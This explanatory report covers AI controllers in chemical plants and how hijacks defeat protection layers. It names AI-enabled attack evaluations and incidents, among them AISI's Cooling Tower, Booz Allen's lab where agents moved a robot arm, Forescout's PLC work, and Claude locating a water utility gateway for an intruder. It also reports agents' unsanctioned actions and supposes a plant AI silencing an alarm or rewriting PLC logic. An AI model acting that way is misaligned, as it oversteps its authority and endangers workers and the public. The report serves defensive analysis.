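Companies replace models for legitimate reasons, such as a change to the plant. An attacker who gains access to the supplier, or to the files on their way to the plant, could substitute a model that behaves normally except in conditions the attacker has chosen. Because the sensor readings are accurate and the update comes from a trusted company through the approved channel, the process data and network traffic may look normal until those conditions occur.

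Engineers can compare two versions of a PLC program line by line, but comparing the millions of numbers inside a large neural network this way reveals little of use. They can instead run the old and new models on the same recorded data and compare the outputs. This would show a broad change in behaviour but might miss one that depends on a rare combination of readings.

CISA notes that if a supplier is secretive, a plant's operators may not know that a product has functions that connect to outside systems or alter normal engineering work. It recommends contracts that require suppliers to list the software and AI models in their products, say where the models run, and let operators switch AI features off.

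### An agent that exceeds its task

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents with internet access deliberately open. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions by the agents against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. The institute found no resulting real-world harm.

If a plant agent switched off an alarm to raise output, as in the earlier reactor example, it would have accurate readings, a legitimate instruction and a valid login, so security software that looks for intruders would find none. To detect this, the plant needs a precise list of what the agent is allowed to do, and something outside the agent that checks its actions against that list.

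Process data can help with detection. Blakely's statistical detectors flagged small setpoint changes that resembled an operator's. But companies install AI partly to run the plant differently from before, so a detector trained only on human operation might raise alarms about useful changes as well as harmful ones.

### One false temperature, four levels of authority

Suppose the stirred reactor is holding its mixture at the correct 90°C. The PLC and the operators' screens show the true temperature, but the reading that reaches the AI is 80°C. The effect depends on what the AI can do with the false reading.

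A read-only system reports that the batch is running cold and predicts a late finish, but it doesn't move any valves. The report could still lead to a poor decision, for instance if a manager uses it to change the recipe.

Suppose an advisory system using a false value recommends raising the setpoint to 100°C. An operator whose screen shows 90°C has good reason to refuse. If the screen took its value from the same false source, the advice would look sensible.

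A system that can write setpoints makes the change itself. The PLC, which is working correctly, reduces the cooling until the mixture is actually at 100°C. The AI's copy then shows 90°C, so the AI stops, leaving the reactor ten degrees too hot and giving off heat faster than planned. If engineers have capped the setpoint at 95°C, the error cannot exceed five degrees. The Yokkaichi model moves valves directly, but fixed limits restrict it in a similar way. An automatic checker helps only if its information is better than the AI's. Alhazmi points out that the model and the checker in the Tennessee Eastman test depended on the same simulator, so an error in the simulator could make both wrong.

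An AI that can rewrite control logic might treat the ten-degree difference between its copy and the PLC's value as a calibration error, and change the PLC's program to match its copy. The PLC would then also read ten degrees too low, so it would heat the mixture to 100°C while the operators' screens showed 90°C. Even after the AI's data was repaired, the new logic would stay in the PLC until someone found it. With enough access, the AI could also change alarms and interlocks. A separate safety system with its own sensor would still measure the true temperature in all four cases.

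This fourth level is now plausible. Vyas and colleagues note that language models can already generate control code, but that the actions they propose rarely come with an auditable record or explicit checks against interlocks and the physics of the process. CISA expects more industrial devices to have built-in AI for modifying control, and advises companies to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

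### What AI adds to older risks

AI gives attackers more places to intervene than a conventional programmable logic controller (PLC) does. They can tamper with the supplier data sheets an AI controller reads or the past records it learns from, neither of which a PLC uses.

AI may also add remote connections to a plant, since some products need the internet to work. CISA prefers that the plant send data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the plant's network. This works for a read-only or advisory system, but a cloud service that writes setpoints needs a connection back into the plant.

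A third problem is that learned models are hard to interpret. When a model issues a strange command, engineers may struggle to tell whether it was attacked or has become less accurate, which may delay recovery.

An intruder who already controls the PLC doesn't need to hijack the AI. The PLC moves the valves, so the intruder can close the cooling valve whatever the AI recommends. The Triton malware reached a Saudi plant's safety controllers in 2017 without using any AI controller. If the false 80°C reading had also reached the PLC, the PLC would have cut the cooling by itself.

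Defences against tampering with the PLC therefore remain necessary whether or not a plant uses AI. *SRLR* (2025) presents a method that works out a controller's logic from recorded data and looks for behaviour that breaks it. The method caught nearly all false controller outputs, but did slightly worse when the controller's settings had been changed to ones close to the originals. Several other detectors struggled to catch a stealthier attack that briefly switched the controller off.

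## How far can AI-assisted attackers get?

On 19 August 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA, the FBI, the Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency warned that unidentified attackers were using AI to write tools for attacking PLCs. Their joint advisory, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (AA26-231A, 2026), concerns controllers in the United States that are open to the internet and either run outdated software or are poorly protected. The tools can read and change the data in these controllers.

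The advisory names six sectors as the main targets: critical manufacturing, energy, water and wastewater, chemicals, food and agriculture, and commercial facilities. The targeted models it lists include safety controllers, which are PLCs that a plant may use to carry out its trips.

The advisory reports no physical harm. The agencies think the attackers are probably studying sites and refining their tools so that they can disrupt operations later. The advisory warns of possible future consequences, including injuries from tampered interlocks and damaged equipment.

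Other attackers had already caused physical effects that summer. Greig (2026) reports in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* that dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had disclosed intrusions about two weeks earlier, allegedly by Iranian attackers targeting PLCs. According to Cybersecurity Dive, some operators temporarily could not monitor their systems, and some had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods. Neither outlet says AI played a part in those effects.

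### Four achievements that headlines merge

News reports about AI and industrial attacks often fail to distinguish between four achievements that differ greatly in difficulty. On the stirred reactor, planning an attack means working out steps that would lead from outside the company to the cooling valve. Reaching the control network means gaining a position from which the attacker can send commands to the PLC. Moving equipment means getting a valve or motor to respond. Causing a chosen accident means producing a particular result, such as a runaway reaction, despite the operators and the trips.

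An attacker can succeed at one of these steps and fail at the next. For example, someone who can open and close the cooling valve but doesn't understand the reaction may only spoil a batch or trigger an automatic shutdown.

### Planning an attack

Frenos, a company that tests industrial systems for security weaknesses, measured only how well AI models plan attacks. It gave ten models information about possible targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and asked them to plan the steps needed to reach a set objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that the study included 2,520 attempts at complete attack plans.

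Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. Another three, which Frenos also considered frontier models, succeeded in only 17.9% to 31.9%. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best foreign one reached 36.2% and the best American one 5.2%. Frenos did not name any of the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or tell whether newer versions do better.

The 90% figure describes plans that nobody carried out, so it may overstate what attackers could achieve. A real attacker would first have to collect the information that Frenos supplied, and a plan can fail if the network differs from its description. The figure could also be too low for a well-equipped attacker. Frenos co-founder Harry Thomas says the researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models and that a better setup might have improved the results.

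### Reaching the control network

Investigators have documented one real intrusion in which an AI model led an attacker towards industrial equipment. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into several Mexican government organisations, including the water utility that serves Monterrey. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, describes what happened at the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 files from the intrusion, most of them malicious scripts that AI had written.

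The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial systems. While exploring the utility's office network, Anthropic's model Claude found a gateway to the control systems within hours, identified it and rated it as an important target. Claude then tried to log in, but ordinary password protection blocked it. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker ever got into the control systems.

Laboratory attacks have gone further. AISI, the UK institute that recorded the agents' unsanctioned actions in July 2026, has a simulated seven-step attack, called Cooling Tower, on an industrial control system. Some of the steps take place on ordinary office-type computers. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this simulation and on a 32-step attack on a corporate network. Each doubling of the computing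 power spent on an attempt added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of this levelling off.

Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model could not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the office-type sections, so the failure showed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model was the first to complete the simulation, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

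Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker may be able to try more than once. At a 30% success rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. On a real network, however, each failed attempt could alert the defenders and make the next one harder.

Later models have done better on office-type networks. Booz Allen, an American consulting and defence contractor, publishes an index of models' hacking abilities. In its update of 28 October 2026, Claude Opus 5 gained full administrative control of the test network in every attempt. The index does not test industrial equipment, but the result matters to plants because the first version of Mythos Preview could not get past the office-type sections of Cooling Tower.

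Every leading American provider that Booz Allen tested limits the use of its strongest models for attacks, through refusals, screening or special authorisation. These limits do not apply to a model running on the attacker's own computer. The Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, which can run that way, scored 70 on Booz Allen's measure of how far a model gets through an intrusion. The best American model scored 86.

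### Moving equipment

Earlier in October 2026, Booz Allen published a separate test of AI models in an isolated laboratory with industrial equipment. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. Starting from a foothold at the edge of the network, they reached the control network in just over 16 minutes. They moved a robot arm, according to *AIエージェント、工場の制御システムへ約16分で到達* (三村, 2026), an article on a Japanese security news site.

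Reports differ about what happened in those 16 minutes. Townsend says it took that long to reach the control network. Daws (2026), in *Booz Allen tests reveal AI breached industrial controls in 16 minutes*, says physical equipment also moved in that time. On Townsend's account, a plant operator could still have some time to respond after the 16 minutes, but on Daws's account there could be none left.

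The test is good evidence that an AI agent can get from the edge of a small industrial network to a machine and make it move, but weaker evidence about chemical plants. A robot arm responds at once, so an agent can see whether its command worked. In a chemical plant, the effects may take hours to appear, as they did after the five moves that shut down Alhazmi's simulated plant.

Researchers at the security company Forescout ran a narrower test on a real PLC. They already had a working attack on one PLC made by WAGO and asked Claude to adapt it to a similar one. Claude succeeded, but a researcher had to guide it out of dead ends and supply technical details. The final stage took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model usage fees. Claude spent most of that time on a single obstacle. After getting past it, Claude needed only 12 minutes to produce two working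 programs that made the PLC send messages over the network.

The researchers then asked Claude to extend the attack so they could control the PLC remotely. One of its attempts permanently disabled the device. Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have done the original job faster and more cheaply without AI, and without disabling the PLC. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which were no longer Anthropic's strongest models by late 2026, so a repeat of the test might need less human help.

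Forescout's attack gained control of the PLC's software but did not command any plant equipment, and the damage at the end was a mistake. A similar mistake on a working reactor could leave the cooling valve without a controller in mid-batch, even if the attacker only wanted to look around. The same thing could happen to a company's own security team. Forescout considers an authorised agent taking a wrong action on physical equipment a more immediate risk than an agent deciding by itself to attack a controller.

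### How the test conditions affect the results

The table compares what the AI had at the start of each case with the most it achieved. None of the five cases resulted in a specific, intended physical accident.

| Test or case | What the AI had at the start | Most it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Frenos | Information about the target | Complete attack plans |
| Monterrey water utility | Access to the office network | Found a gateway to the control systems but did not get in |
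| AISI's Cooling Tower | Access to an undefended network | Completed a simulated attack on a control system |
| Booz Allen's laboratory | A foothold at the edge of the network | Moved a robot arm |
| Forescout | A working attack on a similar PLC, and an expert's help | Ran its own programs on a real PLC, then disabled it by mistake |

AISI says its simulations are easier than many real networks because they have no active defenders or defensive tools, and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore can't say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It plans to add active defences to future tests. Giving the model access also removes a stage at which real attacks can fail, although the August advisory shows that some plants leave their controllers open to the internet, where attackers can find them without help.

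Most of the other results come from companies that sell protection. Frenos sells security testing for industrial systems, and ExecutiveBiz reports that Booz Allen launched a product that leads attacking AI agents into decoys alongside a report on AI-enabled attacks. These companies have a reason to publish alarming results, so readers should see the full methods before relying on a figure such as eight out of eight. But commercial interest does not explain everything, because AISI, a government body, has broadly similar results. Forescout and Dragos also sell security, yet both published findings that make AI look less dangerous than many headlines do. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI that can compromise and disrupt infrastructure by itself.

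Some test conditions also make the models look weaker than they are. AISI capped the computing power for each attempt and expects recent models to do better with more. Several tests used models that their developers have since replaced.

### Is process knowledge still the barrier?

In the clearest recent case of deliberate damage to machinery, an intruder at an Israeli food producer destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The published account gives no indication that the intruder used AI. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) argues that sending commands to a controller has been easy for years, and that the intruder succeeded by understanding refrigeration.

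The same article contrasts this with ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants. Its developers meant it to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but a programming error made it delete itself, and they had never finished the part that would do the damage. Both cases come from the security company Kaspersky's review of roughly forty incidents in the second quarter of 2026. Most involved ordinary phishing, ransomware or backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer, and Kaspersky's researchers call many modern attempts on industrial systems "timid, lazy, or clumsy". On this reading, many people want to damage plants, but few know how, because the knowledge takes years to acquire.

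Others think AI is already removing that barrier. Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that attackers are now limited by time rather than expertise, and that they need less and less time. According to the August advisory, AI dramatically reduces the skill and time needed to write working tools against industrial controllers. In TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*, an expert named Thielemann worries that anyone determined enough can now use AI to learn about a plant's control loops from public drawings and manuals. The experts Alspach (2026) interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* also think AI lowers the barriers for attackers, though they expect it to help defenders too.

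The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of knowledge. There is strong evidence that AI can supply knowledge of networks and devices. In Monterrey, it identified an industrial gateway for an attacker who had not been looking for one, and the August advisory describes attackers who use AI to write their tools. Dragos takes a position between the two sides. It says the AI in Monterrey introduced no new way of attacking industrial systems but reduced how much the attacker needed to know about them.

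Models also have some general knowledge of chemical processes. In Alhazmi's tests, Claude Sonnet 5 usually reached the correct diagnosis, but it chose from a short list of causes in a well-studied simulated plant. Someone planning an accident at a real plant would need to know how that plant differs from textbook examples, including its equipment limits and trip settings. Even a plant's owners may lack some of this knowledge, as the owners of T2 Laboratories did.

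Attackers can steal some of the process knowledge they need. According to Help Net Security, the FBI found that a group believed to be linked to Iran had copied project files from controllers in US government, water and energy facilities. An AI model might help an attacker understand such files, but none of the tests above measured whether a model could use them to cause a particular accident. The need for process knowledge therefore still looks like a real barrier to causing a chosen accident, though it may not last.

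It offers much less protection against cruder harm. The water utilities had floods and interruptions in 2026, and Forescout's PLC stopped working because the model had too little information about the device. Sabin notes that industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may disrupt them.

### Using AI to rehearse attacks

Defenders can use the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do. In summer 2025, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, used Claude Sonnet 4 to recreate attacks on a model of a water treatment plant. According to Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure*, the laboratory runs this "cyber-physical" model for CISA.

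The researchers described an attack in plain language, and Claude turned the description into a chain of actions using tools they had prepared. The laboratory estimates that this took three hours instead of several weeks. When one of the tools failed during a run, Claude found another way to get the same result.

The time saved matters because a defender may need to run the same attack many times, changing a firewall rule or an alarm between runs to see whether the change worked. If each run takes weeks, few plants can repeat it. The three-hour figure is an estimate from the people who built the system, and Anthropic, which reports it, sells the model they used. The account also does not show that the exercise found any weaknesses a human team would have missed.

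Finding a weakness sooner only helps if the plant can fix it. Many operators are short of staff and money, and installing a patch may mean waiting for a shutdown. The August advisory therefore focuses largely on measures that don't depend on AI, such as listing all PLCs, disconnecting them from the internet and restricting who can change them. It also advises owners to check with their contractors, because a supplier with remote access may have connected a controller to the internet without the owner's knowledge.

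## What stands between a hijacked controller and an explosion?

Closing the cooling valve on the stirred reactor starts an accident, but several safeguards have to fail before the vessel bursts. An operator can respond to an alarm, the safety instrumented system (SIS) can shut the reactor down, and a relief valve can let the pressure out. Engineers call each of these a protection layer, meaning a safeguard that can stop the accident even if the others fail. Ordinary faults rarely defeat several layers at once, but an attacker may try to do so.

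### From lost cooling to a burst vessel

A runaway starts because a reaction's heat output rises faster with temperature than the cooling does. As a rule of thumb, a reaction runs about twice as fast for every extra 10°C. The cooling jacket removes heat at a rate of roughly *UA*(*T* − *T*c), where *T* is the temperature of the mixture, *T*c that of the cooling water, *A* the area of the cooled surface and *U* a measure of how easily heat crosses it. If the water is at 20°C and the mixture warms from 90°C to 100°C, the mixture produces about 100% more heat, but the jacket removes only 14% more, because the temperature difference has grown from 70 to 80 degrees. Beyond a certain temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it, even with the cooling valve fully open.

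The first layer of protection is the alarm and the operator. If the operator believes the alarm, they may have time to open a bypass around the cooling valve by hand or stop adding reactant. The second layer is the safety instrumented system (SIS), which shuts down the reactor if the temperature keeps rising.

The third layer is pressure relief. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure forces it open, and a rupture disk is a thin metal plate that bursts at a set pressure. Neither needs electricity or software. Venting can also cool the mixture, because the liquid that boils off carries heat away.

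Containment comes last, and mostly limits the damage. It includes tanks that catch vented material, walls that protect people from a blast, and dikes, the low walls around a vessel that hold spilled liquid. Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, points out that a dike does not stop vapour from spreading. (IPL stands for independent protection layer.)

A reactor at a caramel-colouring plant in Louisville, Kentucky, burst on 12 November 2024, 18 minutes after a valve stuck. The trouble began with a blocked vent, but the reaction then produced heat faster than the cooling system could remove it, as happens when cooling is lost. The times below come from the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026).

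| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:39 pm | The vent valve, which had been holding the pressure at 12 psi, closes without a command |
| 2:40 | The PLC commands the valve to open fully, but it stays shut |
| 2:47 | The temperature passes its setpoint of 149°C. The PLC shuts off the steam and turns on cooling water, but temperature and pressure keep rising |
| 2:53 | A technician tries to open the valve with a wrench |
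| 2:54 | The relief system opens. The pressure dips, then climbs quickly |
| 2:57 | The reactor bursts. The last recorded peak is 237 psi, more than three times its rated maximum |

The explosion killed two people in the control room, which stood 40 feet from the reactor and was not built to withstand a blast. Site procedures required staff to evacuate once the reactor exceeded its safe limits. But the plant had no alarm for those limits and had not properly trained its operators to understand them, so the staff stayed to look for the fault.

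The relief system opened as designed, but it needed to be four times larger. Nobody at the plant knew that the sugar in the recipe could break down so violently. In 2012 the previous owner had tested the ingredients of another product and seen a similar rise in temperature and pressure. It fitted larger relief valves to two reactors used for that product, but did not find out whether other recipes could react the same way. When it installed the reactor that later exploded, it copied the relief system of an older one whose design basis nobody had documented.

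The rupture disk at T2 Laboratories had a different flaw. It was set too high, at 400 psi. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009) concludes that a disk of the same size set at 75 psi would probably have saved the reactor by letting the mixture boil off before a second, unknown reaction began. Once that reaction began, a relief device of any size set at 400 psi was unlikely to help. In laboratory tests, the second reaction raised the pressure by about 32,000 psi per minute. At that rate, the pressure would rise from 400 psi to the reactor's rated 600 psi in less than half a second.

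No attacker was involved at either plant. At both, the safeguard that contained no software failed because its designers did not understand the chemistry.

### Layer of protection analysis

Engineers use layer of protection analysis, which dates from the early 1990s, to estimate how often all the layers will fail together. They take one cause and one consequence, such as a cooling failure and a burst vessel, and list the layers between them. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. Engineers multiply the frequency of the cause by the PFD of every layer to estimate the accident rate.

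A layer counts only if it is independent of both the cause and the other layers. Dowell adds that a layer must detect the problem, decide to act and deflect the accident, and be big, strong and fast enough to do it.

For a first estimate, engineers can take PFDs from standard tables. AIChE gives round figures of 0.01 for a relief valve or a rupture disk and 0.1 for the basic control system. Published values for relief valves range from 0.1 to 0.00001, depending on the service and the maintenance. AIChE also counts the basic control system as a layer only if it had no part in causing the problem, so the safeguards programmed into a hijacked controller don't count.

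Suppose, for illustration, that the stirred reactor's cooling fails once in ten years. The operator misses the problem or acts too late one time in ten, and the SIS and the relief valve each fail one time in a hundred. The reactor would then burst 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 times a year, or once in a million years. The operator's figure assumes an accurate reading, suitable training and enough time, and it doesn't show how often operators respond correctly in practice.

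A company can also work backwards from the risk it will accept. If it will accept one burst in a million years, and the other layers allow one in 10,000 years, the SIS has to stop 99 of every 100 accidents that reach it. Engineers express such requirements as safety integrity levels (SILs), each covering a tenfold range of PFD.

| Level | PFD | Failures when needed |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.1 to 0.01 | Between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100 |
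| SIL 2 | 0.01 to 0.001 | Between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.001 to 0.0001 | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.0001 to 0.00001 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 |

The SIS in the example is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Process plants rarely use SIL 4. According to AIChE, a SIL 1 trip typically has one sensor, one logic processor and one valve, while a SIL 3 trip has several of each. With three sensors, for instance, any two can trip the reactor, so the trip can still work if one sensor has failed.

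The level applies to a complete trip function, from sensor to valve, but the usual calculation covers only its instruments. Dowell argues that this leaves out the most likely failures, such as someone closing the small valve between the vessel and the sensor, or leaving the trip bypassed after maintenance. If the instruments have a combined PFD of 0.005, the trip qualifies as SIL 2. If staff also leave it bypassed by mistake for one week a year, the PFD rises by about 0.019 to 0.024, which is only SIL 1.

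In Dowell's experience, very few existing trips rated SIL 2 or SIL 3 provide more than SIL 1 protection. This is the judgement of a consultant whose firm advises on such systems, not a survey result, but the arithmetic makes it plausible. The same reasoning applies to relief valves, many of which have hand-operated shut-off valves in the pipes on either side. If a worker forgets to reopen one after a repair, the relief valve can't release anything.

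### Adding a hijack to the calculation

Suppose that once in 100 years someone hijacks the AI controller, closes the cooling valve and feeds false readings to the control room. The operator sees a normal batch, so the operator layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises from 0.1 to 1.

Malware has already used false readings of this kind. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while replaying earlier, normal readings to the monitoring system. Blakely's detectors all missed replayed readings too.

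| Cause | Times a year | Operator | SIS | Relief valve | Burst vessels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cooling failure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Hijack, with a separate SIS | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Hijack that also disables the SIS | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 years |
| The same, with a relief valve too small for the reaction | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 100 years |

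With a separate safety instrumented system (SIS), the hijack adds about as much risk as ordinary cooling failures, so the total risk doubles to two in a million a year. If the hijacker can also disable the SIS, the hijack is a hundred times more dangerous than an ordinary cooling failure. If the relief valve is also like the one in Louisville, every such hijack bursts the vessel.

The third row differs so much from the second because multiplying the PFDs is valid only if the layers fail independently. In general, the chance that layers A and B both fail is *P*(A) × *P*(B given A), where *P*(B given A) is the chance that B fails when A already has. For a worn valve and a broken sensor, *P*(B given A) is close to B's ordinary PFD. For an attacker who has taken over the controller and is now attacking the SIS, it could be close to 1, however reliable the SIS is against wear.

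Even a small chance of losing both layers matters. If someone who hijacks the controller also disables the SIS with probability *q*, the reactor bursts on average 0.01 × [*q* + (1 − *q*) × 0.01] × 0.01 times a year. Compared with *q* = 0, the risk from hijacks roughly doubles, to two in a million a year, if *q* is 1%, and rises about elevenfold if *q* is 10%. At 10%, buying a more reliable SIS would barely help because nearly all the risk comes from hijackers disabling it, so the money would be better spent on keeping them out.

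Attacks differ from the model in other ways. Equipment can fail whatever state the plant is in, but an intruder can wait until the trip is in bypass or a relief valve is out for repair, and can try again if an attempt fails. A tampered update from one supplier could also reach many plants in the same week, whereas cooling pumps at different plants fail at different times. The starting figure of one hijack in 100 years is also a guess, since no plant has enough history to measure it.

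Layer of protection analysis is still useful for analysing hijacks, mainly because it shows which layers share a network, a login or a supplier. But its final risk estimate is much less reliable for hijacks than for mechanical faults.

### Triton

In 2017, intruders reached the safety controllers of Petro Rabigh, a refinery and petrochemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. They installed malware called Triton, which altered the controllers, a Schneider Electric product called Triconex. Published accounts describe a human operation and do not mention AI.

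Idaho National Laboratory's *Case Study* (2022) says the intruders had entered the company's office network by May 2017. From there they reached the plant's control network, and then an engineering workstation connected to the safety instrumented system (SIS). Dark Reading's *Indictment of Russian National Offers Glimpse Into Methodical Targeting of Energy Firm* says the affected safety equipment served burners and sulphur recovery.

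As a last defence, the safety controllers had a physical key that engineers had to turn to a "program" position before they could load new logic. But some controllers had been left in that position, and E&E News, which covers the energy industry, reports that the intruders could overwrite only those.

On 2 June, an early version of the malware accidentally made one controller shut down the refinery. Schneider Electric specialists examined the controller in their laboratory and found nothing very unusual. The staff blamed a mechanical fault and restarted the refinery after a week, according to Idaho National Laboratory. The intruders therefore had two more months in the network.

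At 7:43 pm on 4 August, six controllers shut down the plant, although engineers in the control room had seen nothing wrong on their screens or on the plant floor. Inside each controller, redundant processors run the same program and check that their copies agree. The controllers are designed to put the plant into its safe state if this check fails, as it did that day. The FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022) attributes the shutdown to bugs in the malware. The plant was protected partly by good design and partly by the intruders' mistakes, without which the malware might have stayed hidden.

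Idaho National Laboratory reports that the second shutdown lasted ten days and cost about $938,000 in revenue. That seems low for a company with annual sales of more than $9 billion, or about $25 million a day, according to E&E News, though it also says only part of the complex went offline. The $938,000 may cover only part of the loss.

Disabling a safety system leads to an accident only if something else also goes wrong. The US government's industrial response team, quoted by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, notes that "safety systems do not directly control the process", so a plant that is running properly keeps running. In the reactor example, the risk from ordinary cooling failures rises from one in a million to one in 10,000 a year once the SIS has silently stopped working, even if the intruder does nothing more.

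An intruder who controls the process as well as the safety system can create the emergency. E&E News reports that the attackers had shown they could also reach Petro Rabigh's control systems. Julian Gutmanis, who reportedly led the investigation for the Saudi oil company Aramco, said the worst case was a release of poisonous hydrogen sulphide and explosions from high pressure and temperature. According to the FBI, the malware gave the attackers complete remote control of the safety system. After the August shutdown, they broke into a file server to learn how Petro Rabigh had responded.

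The US Treasury imposed sanctions in October 2020 on a Russian government research institute, the Central Scientific Research Institute of Chemistry and Mechanics, for its connection to Triton, as RFE/RL's *U.S. Puts Sanctions On Russian Research Institution Tied to Malware* reports. In June 2021, a US grand jury indicted one of the institute's programmers, Evgeny Viktorovich Gladkikh. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* announced the charges in March 2022. (The other three defendants were accused of a separate campaign.)

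Gladkikh faces three counts: conspiring to damage an energy facility and attempting to damage one, which each carry up to 20 years in prison, and conspiring to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five. The indictment also alleges that the conspirators researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried unsuccessfully to break into the computers of the company that owned them. No court has tested these allegations. The indictment does not name the Saudi plant, but Hart Energy notes that the British government placed it in Saudi Arabia and that earlier accounts identified it as Petro Rabigh.

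According to the indictment, the attackers aimed to damage the plant. E&E News had reported before the charges that their ultimate goal was unknown and that they had probably meant to keep their access and wait. Both accounts may be right, since attackers planning damage might also wait for a suitable moment.

### Keeping a hijacker out of the safety system

Two international standards cover the separation that Petro Rabigh lacked. IEC 61511 sets requirements for safety instrumented systems in process plants, and since its 2016 edition it has required companies to assess security threats to an SIS as well as random failures. IEC 62443, a family of standards on the security of industrial control systems, has companies divide a plant's network into zones and control every connection between them, so the SIS can have its own zone. Its "security levels" describe the capability of the attacker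 that equipment should resist. They are unrelated to safety integrity levels, so a SIL 3 trip may have poor security.

The FBI recommends going further and putting the SIS on an isolated network. The workstation that programs it should connect to nothing else, and staff should keep the controllers in locked cabinets and scan any USB drive before using it there. Separation costs money for extra hardware, spares and training, and the plant loses some of the convenience of buying control and safety as one product. The separation is also never complete, because engineers occasionally have to change the trip logic, and a compromised workstation could then deliver a bad change through the approved route.

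Most plant operators still want to see SIS readings in the control room or store them in the historian. The FBI recommends a one-way gateway for this. Typically one side has a light transmitter and the other only a receiver, so data can leave the SIS but no command can come back. An AI controller could read the safety sensors through such a link but couldn't reach the trip. The plant loses remote maintenance of the SIS, so a specialist has to travel to the site for repairs that a supplier might otherwise make online. The gateway also can't check that the readings it passes on are true.

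The key switch on a safety controller is a cheap way to physically block changes to its program, but it works only if someone turns it back from program mode. The FBI advises plants to audit the keys and show an alarm on operators' screens whenever a controller is in program mode. At Petro Rabigh, such an alarm would have drawn attention to the unlocked controllers before the intruders used them. The main inconvenience is that an engineer has to walk to the cabinet for each change.

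These measures reduce *q* but don't restrict the AI controller, which can still ruin a batch or trip the plant repeatedly. Software checks on the AI's commands may prevent some of that.

### Safeguards with no software

No one can reprogram the spring in a relief valve or the metal sheet in a rupture disc over a network. If the relief valve is large enough for the reaction, it works as well after a hijack as after a pump failure. That is why the third row of the hijack table shows one burst in 10,000 years rather than one in 100.

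Investigators calculated that the Louisville reactor needed a relief valve with an opening of at least 16.7 square inches instead of 4.2, and a 10-inch discharge pipe instead of a 6-inch one. Removing the valve and keeping only the 4-inch rupture disk would also have provided enough capacity. But a burst disk does not close again, so the vessel keeps venting until the pressure is gone. The discharge also needs somewhere safe to go, and if the contents are poisonous, venting them may injure people.

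Other mechanical devices can limit what a controller can do. A metal stop can keep the cooling valve from closing completely, whatever command it receives. A plate with a narrow hole in a feed pipe can cap the flow of reactant. A simple temperature switch, wired directly to an emergency cooling valve, can open it without any computer. Each device reduces flexibility somewhat. The stop on the cooling valve, for instance, would waste steam every time the operators heated a new batch, because some cold water would always be flowing.

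There are hazards that no relief valve can handle:

- A reaction may raise the pressure faster than any opening can release it, as the second reaction at T2 did.
- Unburned fuel can collect in a furnace and explode when something ignites it. Burner controls exist to prevent this, and they were among the systems that Triton's targets protected.
- An open drain or an overfilled tank can release poisonous or flammable liquid with no high pressure at all.

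For these, a plant depends more on its SIS or on holding less hazardous material at once. Suppose a full batch of reactant could heat the mixture by 200°C if all of it reacted without cooling. If workers load everything at the start, a cooling failure early in the batch can raise the temperature by nearly that much. If they add the reactant slowly, so that only a tenth of it is unreacted at any time, closing the feed when cooling fails limits the rise to about 20°C. A mixture at 90°C would then reach about 110°C instead of about 290°C.

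T2's workers instead loaded the sodium metal and the other ingredients for the first step before heating began, so a trip would have had no feed to shut off. The company had also made its batches a third larger in 2005. Adding ingredients gradually takes longer and does not suit every reaction. Storing less on site can mean more frequent deliveries, which moves part of the risk onto roads and railways.

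### Reviewing hazards with an attacker in mind

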